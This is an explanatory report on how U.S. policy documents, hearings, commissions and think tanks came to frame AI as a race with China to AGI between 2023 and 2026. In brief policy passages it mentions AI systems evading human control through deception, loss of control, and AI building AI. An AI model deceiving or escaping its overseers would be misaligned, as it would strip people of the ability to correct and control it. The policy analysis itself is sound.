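# How the United States government came to describe AI as a race to AGI, 2023 to 2026

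## What is AGI race framing, and how does it differ from older talk of an AI race?

AGI race framing describes AI policy as a competition between states to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do nearly any mental work that a person can do. It holds that the first country to build AGI gains a lasting advantage over the others. In American versions the rival is nearly always China. Until about 2023 the idea appeared mostly in philosophy books, research papers and essays. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a crash programme to reach AGI first. Congress put the term AGI into a defence law in December 2025, and in September 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

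U.S. officials were already talking about an AI race before the AGI framing appeared, but they meant competition over markets, technical standards, talent and military uses. Some officials still use the phrase in that older sense, so readers can mistake a document about that competition for one about AGI.

### The basic terms

People who work on AGI have never settled on one definition. A workable one is an AI system that matches or exceeds people across all or nearly all cognitive tasks. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) gives an official definition of AGI as systems that match or exceed people in every kind of mental work and that would also "surpass the sharpest human minds" whatever the task. These two criteria aren't quite consistent, because a system that only equals people would meet the first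 but not the second. The second is already close to what most writers call superintelligence.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. A witness from CSET, a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, explained it to a House subcommittee as the next step in the leading companies' plans, the thing they intend to build once they have AGI. (The administration's new official term, "Super Intelligence", has a much wider meaning and covers ordinary AI too.)

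A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose performance is at or near the best of its time. The Biden White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives nearly the same definition, with performance measured by public benchmarks, or standard tests. Because the best models keep improving, a model that qualified in 2023 may fall far short now.

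Compute is the computing power that developers need to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from specialised chips in large data centres. It matters in policy partly because it is physical. A government can count chips, block their export or speed up the permit for a power line, but it has no comparable control over researchers' ideas.

### How a lead is supposed to become a decisive advantage

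The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the race idea its central concept in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He defined a decisive strategic advantage as "a level of technological and other advantages" sufficient for "complete world domination". Being richer than everyone else or having the best army isn't enough if the others together can still resist.

The argument that AI could carry someone over that bar starts with AI systems becoming good enough at AI research to improve AI themselves. The improved systems would then do better research and produce still better systems, speeding up progress. Writers call this an intelligence explosion.

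Second, the leader's margin widens. A little arithmetic shows why this could happen even if the rival never falls further behind in time. Suppose capability doubles every *d* months and the rival is *L* months behind. The leader is then ahead by a factor of 2^(L/d). With a lag of six months and a doubling time of a year, the factor is about 1.4. If the doubling time shrinks to one month, the same lag of six months gives a factor of 64. (The numbers are only an illustration, and "capability" is not something anyone can measure so neatly.)

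Third, the margin turns into power over rivals. In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out this step in order to criticise it: AGI automates most or all labour, many AGI systems working together speed up economic growth and technological progress, and a massive economic and technological lead becomes a military one.

Whether one team could gain a decisive advantage from AI depends mostly on how fast the technology improves. In Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, participants considered a team with a billion-dollar budget whose productivity rises 10,000-fold. Its output would be about ten trillion dollars, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano described as still a modest fraction of the world's total. He agreed with Bostrom that a very fast jump, especially one that surprised the world,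 could give a decisive advantage. Without such a jump, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. Grace added that as long as most improvement in the leading system still comes from outside it, the rest of the world is probably improving about as fast.

The United States already produces roughly a quarter of world output, so it would need to multiply its resources far less than a billion-dollar team would to gain a decisive advantage. Grace made a similar point about the atomic bomb, which might have let the United States dominate the world in 1945 but would hardly have let a small group do so. This is one reason the argument applies easily to governments, though Bostrom's readers often discussed it in terms of a single project or machine. But a country gains the advantage only if it controls the AI it has built, because otherwise the AI itself holds the advantage.

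### Two races with one name

Older talk of an AI race is usually dated to July 2017, when China's State Council published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. After that, US officials commonly spoke of an AI race with China, and the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress set up in 2018, provided an official forum for such talk. The South China Morning Post still describes the contest as a race for "global AI leadership" in which Beijing wants to be a world leader by 2030.

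Someone can hold that view without believing that AGI is possible. Biden's 2024 memorandum is a good example of the view. It warned that the United States "risks losing ground to strategic competitors", and the feared loss was of a technological edge, which a country can have more or less of and can win back.

The race to AGI has a finish line. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count an actor as racing only if its primary goal in making decisions about frontier AI is to reach AGI before others. They include a decisive advantage for the winner in their definition because a race needs a clear end state, which is why nobody speaks of a GDP race. Without that advantage, the loser could catch up later, so losing would be less frightening.

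Two statements from 2025 show that talk of winning the race can carry either meaning. In June, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told the House committee on China that the United States "can win the race to build powerful AI" (*Testimony of Jack Clark*, 2025). By powerful AI he meant a major advance on present systems, something like a country of geniuses in a data centre. In September, Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, explained how the administration defined winning. "The metric is market share", he said, meaning the share of the world that uses American chips, models and applications (Axios, *How the White House defines the AI race with China*, 2025).

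If a Chinese laboratory built AGI first while most of the world's data centres still ran on American chips, the United States would have lost the race by Clark's definition but would be winning by Krishnan's, at least at first. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, also described winning in terms of market share. According to MeriTalk, he told an audience that if American technology made up, say, 80 percent of global compute in five years, "that's winning". The two definitions can also support opposite policies, since selling chips abroad raises market share but may give a rival the means to build AGI.

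Urgency alone does not identify the race to AGI, because a speaker can be very alarmed about losing a race without having a finish line in mind. Sacks is an example. In August 2025, he called AGI overhyped, as Fortune (2025) reported. That same weekend, he was pleased that five American companies were competing closely and that no single model looked likely to dominate, according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). Yet he kept talking about a race. After the release of the Chinese model Kimi K3, he warned that the United States was in danger of losing it, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), and he used the warning to argue for light regulation.

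At the hearing where Clark testified, Mark Beall (2025), a former Pentagon official, explicitly separated the two: "We're not in one AI race with China – we're in two." The first was a familiar great-power competition for commercial, military and geopolitical advantage, which he wanted America to win. The second was a race toward superintelligence, which he thought could not be won by any country, "only survived".

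Few speakers separate the two framings this carefully, and even scholars sometimes confuse them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite the title of the Trump administration's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025, "Winning the Race", as an example of political support for racing to AGI. But the administration's own summary of the plan justifies winning in terms of leadership: "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the global standards". The commission of 2024 used both vocabularies in a single recommendation. It asked Congress to fund a programme for "racing to and acquiring" AGI, and a few lines later named the goal as "U.S. AGI leadership".

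### Six claims to look for

The word "race" alone is weak evidence that a document describes a race to AGI, so it helps to break that idea into separate claims and check the document for each one.

1. **AGI is near.** Look for a date or a number of years. Biden's memorandum, in which AI "may continue to become more powerful and general-purpose", falls short of this.
2. **The first to reach it gains a decisive advantage.** The test is permanence, or dominance over all rivals. "Economic benefits" or "an edge" is the leadership version.
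3. **China is racing for it.** The claim has to concern AGI. Evidence that China invests heavily in AI, or wants to lead in it by 2030, is evidence about the other race.
4. **Compute decides the outcome.** This one turns up in both races. Biden's officials tied the American lead to advanced chips and data centres without any mention of AGI, so it proves little when it stands alone.
5. **Loss of control is a serious danger.** Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Fear of what China's government might do with AI is a different fear, although speakers often run the two together.
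6. **The government should therefore speed up, slow down or cooperate.** The premises do not settle which. Beall wanted America to out-compete China commercially and also to stay open to a narrow deal on superintelligence, if the two sides could verify it.

The list overlaps with the four assumptions that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find behind the case for racing: that AGI is feasible soon, that controlling it gives a decisive advantage, that a nation's security depends on who holds that advantage, and that someone else is racing or is likely to. The list also includes compute, which connects the argument to chips and power plants, and loss of control, about which people who share all the other premises tend to disagree.

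Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the racer's view as a prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle from game theory. If neither country races, each gets 3. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. (Only the order of the numbers matters.) Racing gives a country more whatever its rival does, 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races, so both race and get 2 when they could have had 3. In this model, claim 3 is a belief about what the rival will do, and claim 5 changes the payoffs. If racing alone is dangerous enough that its value drops from 4 to below 3, a government that expects its rival to hold back does better by holding back too. The decision then depends on whether the two governments can trust and verify each other, and the possibility that the rival is racing is no longer enough to justify racing.

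The combination also affects what sacrifices seem justified. In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, an early warning published by the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, O'Shaughnessy (2023) argued that belief in the imminent arrival of superintelligence could push decisions on China's access to chips toward extreme options. Superintelligence had already come up in congressional hearings and at the UN Security Council, though he thought the claims about it were speculative. Whether he was right about those claims is a separate question from whether officials came to believe them.

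### What each kind of document can bind anyone to do

A statement about AGI in a law is much stronger evidence of what the government has adopted than a statement in a hearing.

An **executive order** is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It binds agencies, but it reaches companies only through powers the president already has under the Constitution or a statute. It cannot rewrite a statute, and a later president can revoke it. Trump repealed Biden's main AI order during his first week back in office, according to the R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*. His own order on terminology, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), leaves the legal definition unchanged. Agencies must use "Super Intelligence" on websites and in reports, but the order defines the term as whatever the existing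 statute calls artificial intelligence. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, but only Congress can enact it.

A **national security memorandum** works much like an executive order, but it goes to fewer recipients and often has a classified part. Biden sent his to cabinet secretaries and agency heads. In the final section, he made its tasks subject to available funds and specified that it created no rights enforceable in court. The memorandum also set up safety testing of frontier models, which was voluntary for the companies.

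A **commission report** is not binding. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Executive Summary* (2024) describes the commission's mandate as "to monitor, investigate, and report to Congress", and Congress may ignore its recommendations. The 273-page report of the House's bipartisan AI task force, which Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi (2025) examine in *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI*, is not binding either. The AI Action Plan carries more political weight because it states presidential policy, but it too needs orders, agency rules or laws to take effect.

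A **hearing** produces testimony and a transcript. Witnesses give their own or their employer's views, and no one has to act on them. The committee picks the title, which is some evidence of its leaders' views. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party gave *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025) the subtitle "Why U.S. AI Must Lead". In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee held a hearing titled *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party*, where a witness from FDD (2026), a hawkish think tank, testified. In April the select committee heard from Yusuf Mahmood (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump.

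An **NDAA provision** is part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets US defence policy. It binds the Pentagon until it expires or Congress changes it, although the money usually comes through separate acts. The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) required the Secretary of Defense to set up a committee of senior officials by 1 April 2026. The members must study the paths that could lead to AGI and assess "any pursuit or development" of it by adversaries, which leaves claim 3 for them to assess. Their report is due by 31 January 2027, and the section expires at the end of that year. Congress did not define AGI in the section, and it dropped the name "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee", which Senator Mike Rounds had proposed in an earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025).

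### Main documents, 2023 to 2026

| Date | Document | Whom it binds | Bearing on the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 Oct 2023 | Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI (Biden) | Mainly agencies; revoked January 2025 | Called for the memorandum of 2024 |
| 24 Oct 2024 | National Security Memorandum 25 (Biden) | National security agencies | Leadership; compute as a source of the US lead |
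| 19 Nov 2024 | US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, annual report | No one | "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI |
| 17 Dec 2024 | House bipartisan AI task force, final report | No one | Leadership in AI innovation |
| 23 Jan 2025 | Executive order "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence" (Trump) | Agencies | "Global AI dominance" |
| 25 Jun 2025 | House China committee hearing, "Algorithms and Authoritarians" | No one | Witnesses describe both races |
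| 23 Jul 2025 | AI Action Plan, with three executive orders | Plan: no one; orders: agencies | "Global dominance" through the largest AI ecosystem |
| 31 Jul 2025 | S. 2604 (Rounds) | No one, as a bill | Proposed a Pentagon committee on AGI |
| 18 Dec 2025 | NDAA for fiscal year 2026, section 1535 | Secretary of Defense | Committee to study AGI and rivals' pursuit of it |
| 14 Jan 2026 | House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing | No one | "Winning the AI Arms Race" |
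| 16 Apr 2026 | House China committee hearing | No one | Testimony on AI competition with China |
| 29 Sep 2026 | Executive order "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence" (Trump) | Agencies | Renames AI; legal definition unchanged |

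## What did the Biden administration's 2023 order and 2024 memorandum say about AGI and rivals?

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register) on 30 October 2023, eleven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its opening line describes AI's "extraordinary potential for both promise and peril". The order then lists AI's possible harms, starting with fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation, followed by job losses and stifled competition, and finally risks to national security.

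Biden then gave federal agencies eight principles to follow, covering safety, competition between companies, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI and American leadership in the world. None of them mentions China or AGI. In the principle on leadership, Biden wrote that a leading country had to build safeguards and spread them abroad as well as develop new technology. He promised to promote safety principles with other nations, "including our competitors".

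In section 4.2 of the 2023 order, the part that mattered most to the big AI companies, Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president powers over industry, to make companies report very large training runs. They had to describe their training plans, their protection against theft and the results of their safety tests. The threshold was 10^26 operations, meaning single steps of arithmetic such as an addition. For models that learn mainly from biological sequence data it was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Anyone with a computing cluster theoretically capable of 10^20 operations a second had to report that too. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the main threshold in about eleven and a half days.

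This threshold let officials learn about the largest projects while they were under way, regardless of what they produced. It has no direct connection to AGI, since nobody knows how many operations AGI would take.

The order comes closer to AGI in defining a "dual-use foundation model" as a large general model that does well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Biden gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading "human control or oversight" through deception or obfuscation. The third is a loss-of-control risk, and it appeared in the order more than a year before a congressional commission recommended racing to AGI.

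In section 4.8 of the order, Biden asked for a separate memorandum on national security, and rivals were much more central to that document. An official on the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach to Harnessing the Power of AI* (2024) told reporters that the president had wanted the memorandum so that "we maintain our edge over rivals", with safeguards to protect American values.

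### How the memorandum described progress and competitors

Biden signed the memorandum on 24 October 2024. It is nearly 40 pages long, according to CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, and has a classified annex whose subjects include countering adversaries' use of AI.

The White House text comes closest to a forecast in its first section. Biden wrote that nobody can predict technological change with certainty, but that the "foundational drivers" of recent progress "show little sign of abating". He named four: compounding algorithmic improvements, more efficient hardware, industry's growing willingness to invest, and larger sets of training data. He did not say how much ability these could produce, or by when, so the passage does not predict AGI.

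Biden warned that the country risked "losing ground to strategic competitors" if the government did not move with "responsible speed" to use AI for national security and to keep American AI safe. The warning concerned the government's own conduct, so the United States could fall behind even while its companies had the best models in the world, because the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies were slow to use them.

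Biden expressed more concern about the companies in a later passage. He wrote that America had a head start, but that competitors were "working hard to catch up" and might soon spend more on research than American developers could match without government support. He was referring to AI generally and did not accuse anyone of trying to build AGI.

In the first section, Biden also wrote that national security agencies had pioneered radar, the Global Positioning System and nuclear propulsion "to gain a decisive edge". Readers who know Bostrom's work could easily mistake the phrase for an echo of his "decisive strategic advantage". All three technologies mattered greatly in war, but none let the United States permanently dominate every rival, and the Soviet navy had its own nuclear submarines within a few years. The list omits the atomic bomb, the obvious choice for anyone seeking a precedent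 for permanent dominance.

### What Biden told the agencies to do

Biden wrote that the United States had to keep developing the most sophisticated AI semiconductors and building the most advanced data centres "to retain its lead". He told the office of the White House chief of staff to work with the Energy Department on faster permits for clean power generation, transmission lines and fibre links. He took this work further in an order on AI infrastructure in January 2025.

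He also declared the lawful entry of skilled foreigners a national security priority. He ordered the State, Defense and Homeland Security departments to use all their legal authority to bring such people in quickly, and gave the national security adviser 90 days to get agencies working on ways to speed up visas.

The instructions on spying are among the most specific. Biden wrote that foreign states "almost certainly" want to obtain American AI work and use it themselves. He gave intelligence officials 90 days to review their collection priorities and 180 days to find the points where a foreign power could disrupt or compromise the AI supply chain. The committee that reviews foreign investment had to consider whether a deal would expose training methods or "critical technical artifacts", which include a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training. Someone who copies the weights can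 run the model without paying to train it. The White House fact sheet, *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024), described competitors' operations against American AI companies as a top-tier priority for intelligence collection.

The memorandum's public text contains no new export controls. National security adviser Jake Sullivan was already promising a separate policy on the spread of advanced chips. That policy became the AI diffusion rule of January 2025.

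Then there are the tests. Biden made the AI Safety Institute, a small body in the Commerce Department, the government's main contact with AI developers. It had 180 days to pursue tests of at least two frontier models before their release, provided that the companies cooperated. The testers had to examine whether a model could

- aid offensive cyber operations;
- speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons;
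- carry out malicious behaviour autonomously;
- automate the development and deployment of other models with such capabilities.

People worried about an intelligence explosion would look for the last item, because AI that builds AI is the first step in their argument. But "such capabilities" refers back to the other items, so the testers had to ask only whether a model could produce other models with the dangerous capabilities listed before it. Biden did not ask them here to test whether a model could speed up AI research in general.

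Biden assigned classified tests for cyberattack risks to the National Security Agency and those for nuclear and radiological risks to the Energy Department. The Energy Department had to complete a first nuclear evaluation within 30 days of getting access to a frontier model.

### Counting the words

These are the counts for the memorandum's public text, leaving out the title and subject line.

| Term | Times | Use |
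|---|---|---|
| AGI, or artificial general intelligence | 0 | |
| Superintelligence | 0 | |
| Race | 0 | |
| China, Chinese or PRC | 0 | |
| Lead | 6 | Four times about the standing of the United States |
| Leadership | 7 | In AI, in its military and intelligence uses, and in setting global norms |
| Competitors | 6 | Always foreign, never named |
| General-purpose | 6 | Of models, systems and capabilities |

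The zero count for China is the least informative, because officials who write public directives often say "strategic competitors" instead of naming a country. Sullivan named China or the PRC eight times when he presented the memorandum on the day Biden signed it.

The memorandum does not use the word "race", but Castro (2024) wrote in *National Security Reminds Policymakers What Is at Stake for the United States* that it showed how seriously the administration took the threat of "losing the global AI race". That is a fair enough description of the race for AI leadership, though Biden also wrote that success would depend partly on American leadership in developing global norms, and the memorandum uses "human rights" more than fifteen times, well over twice as often as "competitors".

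The zero counts for "AGI" and "superintelligence" matter more, because agencies carry out the tasks they are given, and none was given the task of finding out how near AGI was or whether China was trying to build it. Congress didn't give the Pentagon a task of that kind until December 2025. Sullivan didn't use either word in his speech, so legal drafting alone doesn't explain the omission. The count cannot show what the drafters believed or what is in the annex.

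### What the officials said

Sullivan (2024) gave his speech, *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, at the National Defense University to an audience of rising military and intelligence officers. He said he had asked laboratory heads, engineers and researchers what to expect next and had heard "a spectrum of views". At one end, experts thought AI's abilities would keep growing exponentially, "building on themselves", and that this could happen well within the decade. At the other, experts thought progress had levelled off or soon would, so the main work lay in applying what already existed.

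The first view is close to the idea of an intelligence explosion, though he neither used that term nor endorsed the view. He told the officers that his job was to make the government ready for "every scenario along the spectrum".

When he turned to rivals, he talked mostly about deployment. "Our lead is not guaranteed", he said, and competitors could pull ahead by deploying AI faster even if America had the best models. He compared this to having the best team and losing "because we didn't put it on the field". This is an odd emphasis for someone who believes in a race to AGI, since the best model would win that race. He asked for tens or even hundreds of gigawatts of new clean power, complained that Congress was underfunding science while China raised its science budget by 10 percent a year, and defended talks with Beijing on AI risk. Officials from the two countries had met in Geneva that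 May.

By January he sounded more alarmed. The Washington Examiner's *AI poses greatest geopolitical threat to US* quotes him telling reporters, "We have to stay ahead, and we have to shape the rules." A few days later, with three days left in the job, he telephoned two reporters to warn of catastrophe, and they published the warning in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). That article contains the strongest evidence that China dominated the administration's private thinking. The reporters wrote that every background conversation with Biden's senior team came back to China and that the aim behind each decision was to stop the Chinese from getting there first. They paraphrased the team as saying "Nothing else matters."

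Those words are the reporters' summary of talks with several unnamed people, not a quotation from Sullivan, and "basically" suggests a loose one. Sullivan's quoted words are milder. He said that he was not "an AI doomer", that the risks included the spread of very lethal weapons and the loss of jobs, and that Trump should try to work with Xi Jinping on a global framework. He also conceded the investor Marc Andreessen's point that a national security adviser should care whether the world's AI applications run "on American rails". The Trump White House would make a similar argument about market share later in the year.

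The reporters also wrote that there would not be "one winner", because other countries would soon match any great advance through research or theft. So even the most anxious parts of the article express a fear of losing to China, but not the idea that the winner would gain a lasting, decisive advantage.

Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, came closer to predicting AGI than Sullivan had. After leaving office, he told Klein (2025), in the New York Times podcast *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, that extraordinarily capable systems would probably arrive during Trump's presidency. He disliked the term AGI and doubted that a system able to do almost any cognitive task would quite appear within four years, but he expected "something like that". He based this on trend lines that had looked very clear from the White House, which recalls the memorandum's line about the drivers of progress.

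Klein then asked Buchanan why getting to AGI before China was, as Klein saw it, the controlling priority of AI policy. Buchanan did not dispute the premise. He answered that "profound economic and military" and intelligence capabilities would follow from AGI or transformative AI, and that America had to "continue to lead". He quoted President Kennedy's 1962 argument that only a preeminent United States could help decide whether space became a place of peace or war.

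Klein pressed Buchanan to describe a world where China reached AGI first. Buchanan picked what he called a narrow case: cyber operations and intelligence analysis. He said he wouldn't want to live in a world where China had those capabilities and the United States did not. That would be a serious loss, but he did not describe Chinese domination or say that America could never recover. Klein described a race to AGI more explicitly in his question than Buchanan did in his answer.

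### Preparation for AGI, or ordinary technology policy?

Buchanan's account is good evidence that the administration was preparing for AGI without naming it. *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, a forum thread about the interview, quotes from the edited transcript, where he says the administration was "building a foundation for something that was coming" after it left office. He described chip controls as a "robustly good thing" to do early, to create space.

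Officials appear to have had AGI in mind as early as 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy* describes a planning exercise that Sullivan ran from the Situation Room that year. Officials considered how an AI arms race with China might turn out, from trade wars to real wars and possibly the arrival of AGI.

Parts of the memorandum fit this account well. Someone expecting AGI would want to test models that act alone or build other models, protect model weights because their theft could quickly erase a lead, and start on power lines years in advance. The fact sheet's "fundamental premise" was that advances at the frontier would have significant implications for national security "in the near future". Officials could also have avoided the term AGI for ordinary reasons, since it had no agreed definition and at least one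 of Biden's senior advisers strongly disliked it.

But most of the memorandum is unrelated to AGI. Much of it covers procurement, hiring, the sharing of computers between agencies and the duties of chief AI officers. Biden listed nine kinds of risk from the agencies' own use of AI, including privacy harms, bias, poorly trained staff and data leaking from classified systems, but not superhuman machines. He also gave agencies up to 540 days for guidance on AI models of biology and chemistry, and asked for yearly reports for at least five years, which is a slow schedule if AI may transform the world within two.

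Buchanan may also have remembered the purpose of the 2024 memorandum as clearer than it was. Officials had worked on it for most of that year, and he was speaking in March 2025, while expectations about AGI were changing. Klein said that people in AI laboratories and in government had recently cut their forecasts for AGI from five, ten or fifteen years to two or three.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology companies, also relies on the interview in *The AGI Mythology*, which argues that both the Biden and Trump administrations pushed American firms ahead in a "race to AGI". It cites Trump's AI order of January 2025 as well. The memorandum would have been weaker support because it doesn't contain the phrase.

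Sullivan's speech explains the mixture better than either reading alone. If the government has to be ready for both a plateau and an explosion in AI progress, sensible officials will look for measures that help in both cases, such as more electricity and protection against theft. Testing whether models can build other models is an inexpensive precaution against the fast case, and rules for buying software matter most in the slow one. Biden's officials took AGI seriously enough to plan for it, but they never claimed in anything they published that the first country to build it would win for good.

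### What survived January 2025

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to a note in *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. The revocation removed the basis for the duty to report large training runs.

The revocation did not cover the memorandum, which was a separate document. But Biden left office 88 days after signing it, and only two of the numbered deadlines in its public text fell within that time, for a working group on procurement and a coordinating group of AI officers. The reviews of visas and intelligence priorities were due two days after Trump's inauguration, and the first model tests were due in April. Buchanan told Klein that there "wasn't a ton of time" to build on the offer of help to the laboratories, and that he hoped the Trump administration would treat their security as a priority.

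In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center remained AI companies' contact for voluntary tests, and the department listed cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons among the risks the center would examine.

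## Which think tanks, essays and people carried the idea of an AGI race into Washington?

Biden's officials did not publicly call for a race to AGI, but while they were in office other people were already bringing the idea to Washington. Some of these people had spent years on competition with China and took up AGI only later, while others had long worried about AGI before turning to China. They promoted the idea through a federal commission, several think tanks, a dinner club for investors and politicians, and two long essays that circulated well beyond the AI industry.

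It is hard to establish how much any of these think tanks, essays or people mattered. The best evidence would be an official document that cites the text. A writer who later holds office has probably brought the idea along, though other officials may not have adopted it. A report that a politician read an essay is weaker evidence, because politicians read much that they ignore. Similar wording proves almost nothing, since two writers can pick up a phrase from the same newspaper.

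### Eric Schmidt's commission and its successor

Congress created the National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI) in a 2018 defence law. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and members of Congress and the secretaries of defense and commerce chose the commissioners, according to The Washington Times (2021). The 15 commissioners included senior figures from Amazon, Oracle, Microsoft and Google, and Jason Matheny, who then ran CSET, the research centre at Georgetown.

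In March 2021 the commission sent Congress its final report. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Robert Work, the vice chair and a former deputy secretary of defense, wrote that "we must win the AI competition" with China, which they described as "an AI peer in many areas". They took seriously China's ambition to become the world's AI leader within a decade, and they feared that the United States would lose its lead. They asked for what a country needs in a long contest: a technology council in the White House, a new academy for digital staff, easier immigration for skilled people and $40 billion for research.

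In the executive summary of NSCAI's *Final Report*, the commissioners wrote that "the race for AI supremacy is not like the space race to the moon", with a single finish line, because AI is not a single breakthrough. NSCAI's *Artificial Intelligence in Context* describes the AI of the day as having "narrow and deep competencies", fundamentally different from human ones. The South China Morning Post's *US must face artificial intelligence competition from China* quotes the commissioners' view that America could compete without ending joint AI research or cutting off all technology trade with China.

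Two passages were still useful to people who later argued for a race to AGI. The commissioners wrote that advances in AI "build on themselves and confer significant first-mover advantages". This is most of Bostrom's argument for a decisive advantage, though they called the advantage "significant" rather than "decisive". They also recommended that the United States stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips and work with allies to control exports of chip-making equipment. By the spring of 2021, an official body had already argued for chip controls on grounds that did not depend on AGI.

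The commission closed that autumn. Schmidt then founded the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a non-profit, and Ylli Bajraktari, NSCAI's executive director according to its *Staff List*, went with him to run it. SCSP was writing about AGI by May 2024, when it published its *Vision for Competitiveness* (2024). It wrote that the country had to "prepare, invest, and organize" for increasingly powerful AI, including AGI, and that other nations would strive for it too. A press summary from NewsUSA lists AGI ahead of biotechnology, advanced chips and energy among six technologies that would determine national power. The paper came out a month before Leopold Aschenbrenner published the essay often credited with bringing AGI into security policy, so Schmidt's staff cannot have taken the subject from the published essay.

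SCSP made its fullest case for a race in January 2025, in its *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump’s Transition Team*. Its senior adviser PJ Maykish also presented the memo in an SCSP podcast, *AGI with PJ Maykish*. The stated goal was "U.S. domination of the AGI Presidency". SCSP wanted several "Manhattan-styled programs" running at once, arguing that AGI depends less on hardware than the space race did and that the country could afford more than one. A general would lead the construction of a large AGI computing cluster on a military base near Washington. A steering committee would report directly to the president, like the one that started work on the atomic bomb in 1940. The National Security Council would also prepare options to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems that other countries had turned into weapons.

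SCSP's evidence that China was racing to AGI was weaker than these proposals required. It named two Beijing research institutes that openly aimed to achieve AGI and cited Xi Jinping's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, which concerns leadership in AI rather than AGI. It also noted that China generated about twice as much electricity as the United States in 2022. It cited a blog post by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and an article by Bajraktari himself to support the claim that the "next level of AGI" would arrive within the year. SCSP promised American dominance "for the next century" but did not discuss losing control of AI.

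The memo's cover addresses it to the transition team, but that doesn't show that anyone on the team read it. By January 2025 the US-China commission had already recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI, so SCSP may have been following an official body rather than leading one.

Schmidt's own position is harder to identify. In their book, Schmidt, Henry Kissinger and Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, describe states rushing to get AGI first and write that "a security dilemma of existential nature awaits". The international security scholar Jon Lindsay (2025) quotes that line in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* and complains that the book makes AI a source of order on one page and of chaos on another. Almost any policy, he argues, can follow from premises that contradict each other. Schmidt's next steps partly support this criticism. Two months after SCSP's memo, he co-wrote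 "Superintelligence Strategy", which advised the government against a Manhattan Project for AGI, as Fortune (2025) reported.

He also had access to officials beyond what he published. In *Playing Both Sides*, Winters (2022), a lawyer at a privacy group, summarised Politico's reporting that Schmidt's philanthropy, Schmidt Futures, indirectly paid the salaries of several people in the White House science office, including one who became its chief of staff. Winters added that Schmidt was heavily invested in AI companies. This shows contact with people in office, but it dates from 2022, two years before SCSP's "Vision", so we can learn little from it about AGI.

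### Open Philanthropy's money and the people who moved

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is a foundation that mainly spends the money of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Members of the movement often count an AI catastrophe among the worst dangers ahead, and the foundation has been the largest private funder of work on that danger.

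It gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, nearly all of the centre's funding, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). CSET's researchers were writing about chips well before most of Washington. In a 2020 paper, Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn argued that democracies should keep China dependent on them for advanced chips by restricting sales of chipmaking machines. A paper that year by Ben Buchanan, also at CSET, described AI as a product of data, algorithms and computing power, giving officials a simple reason to look at compute.

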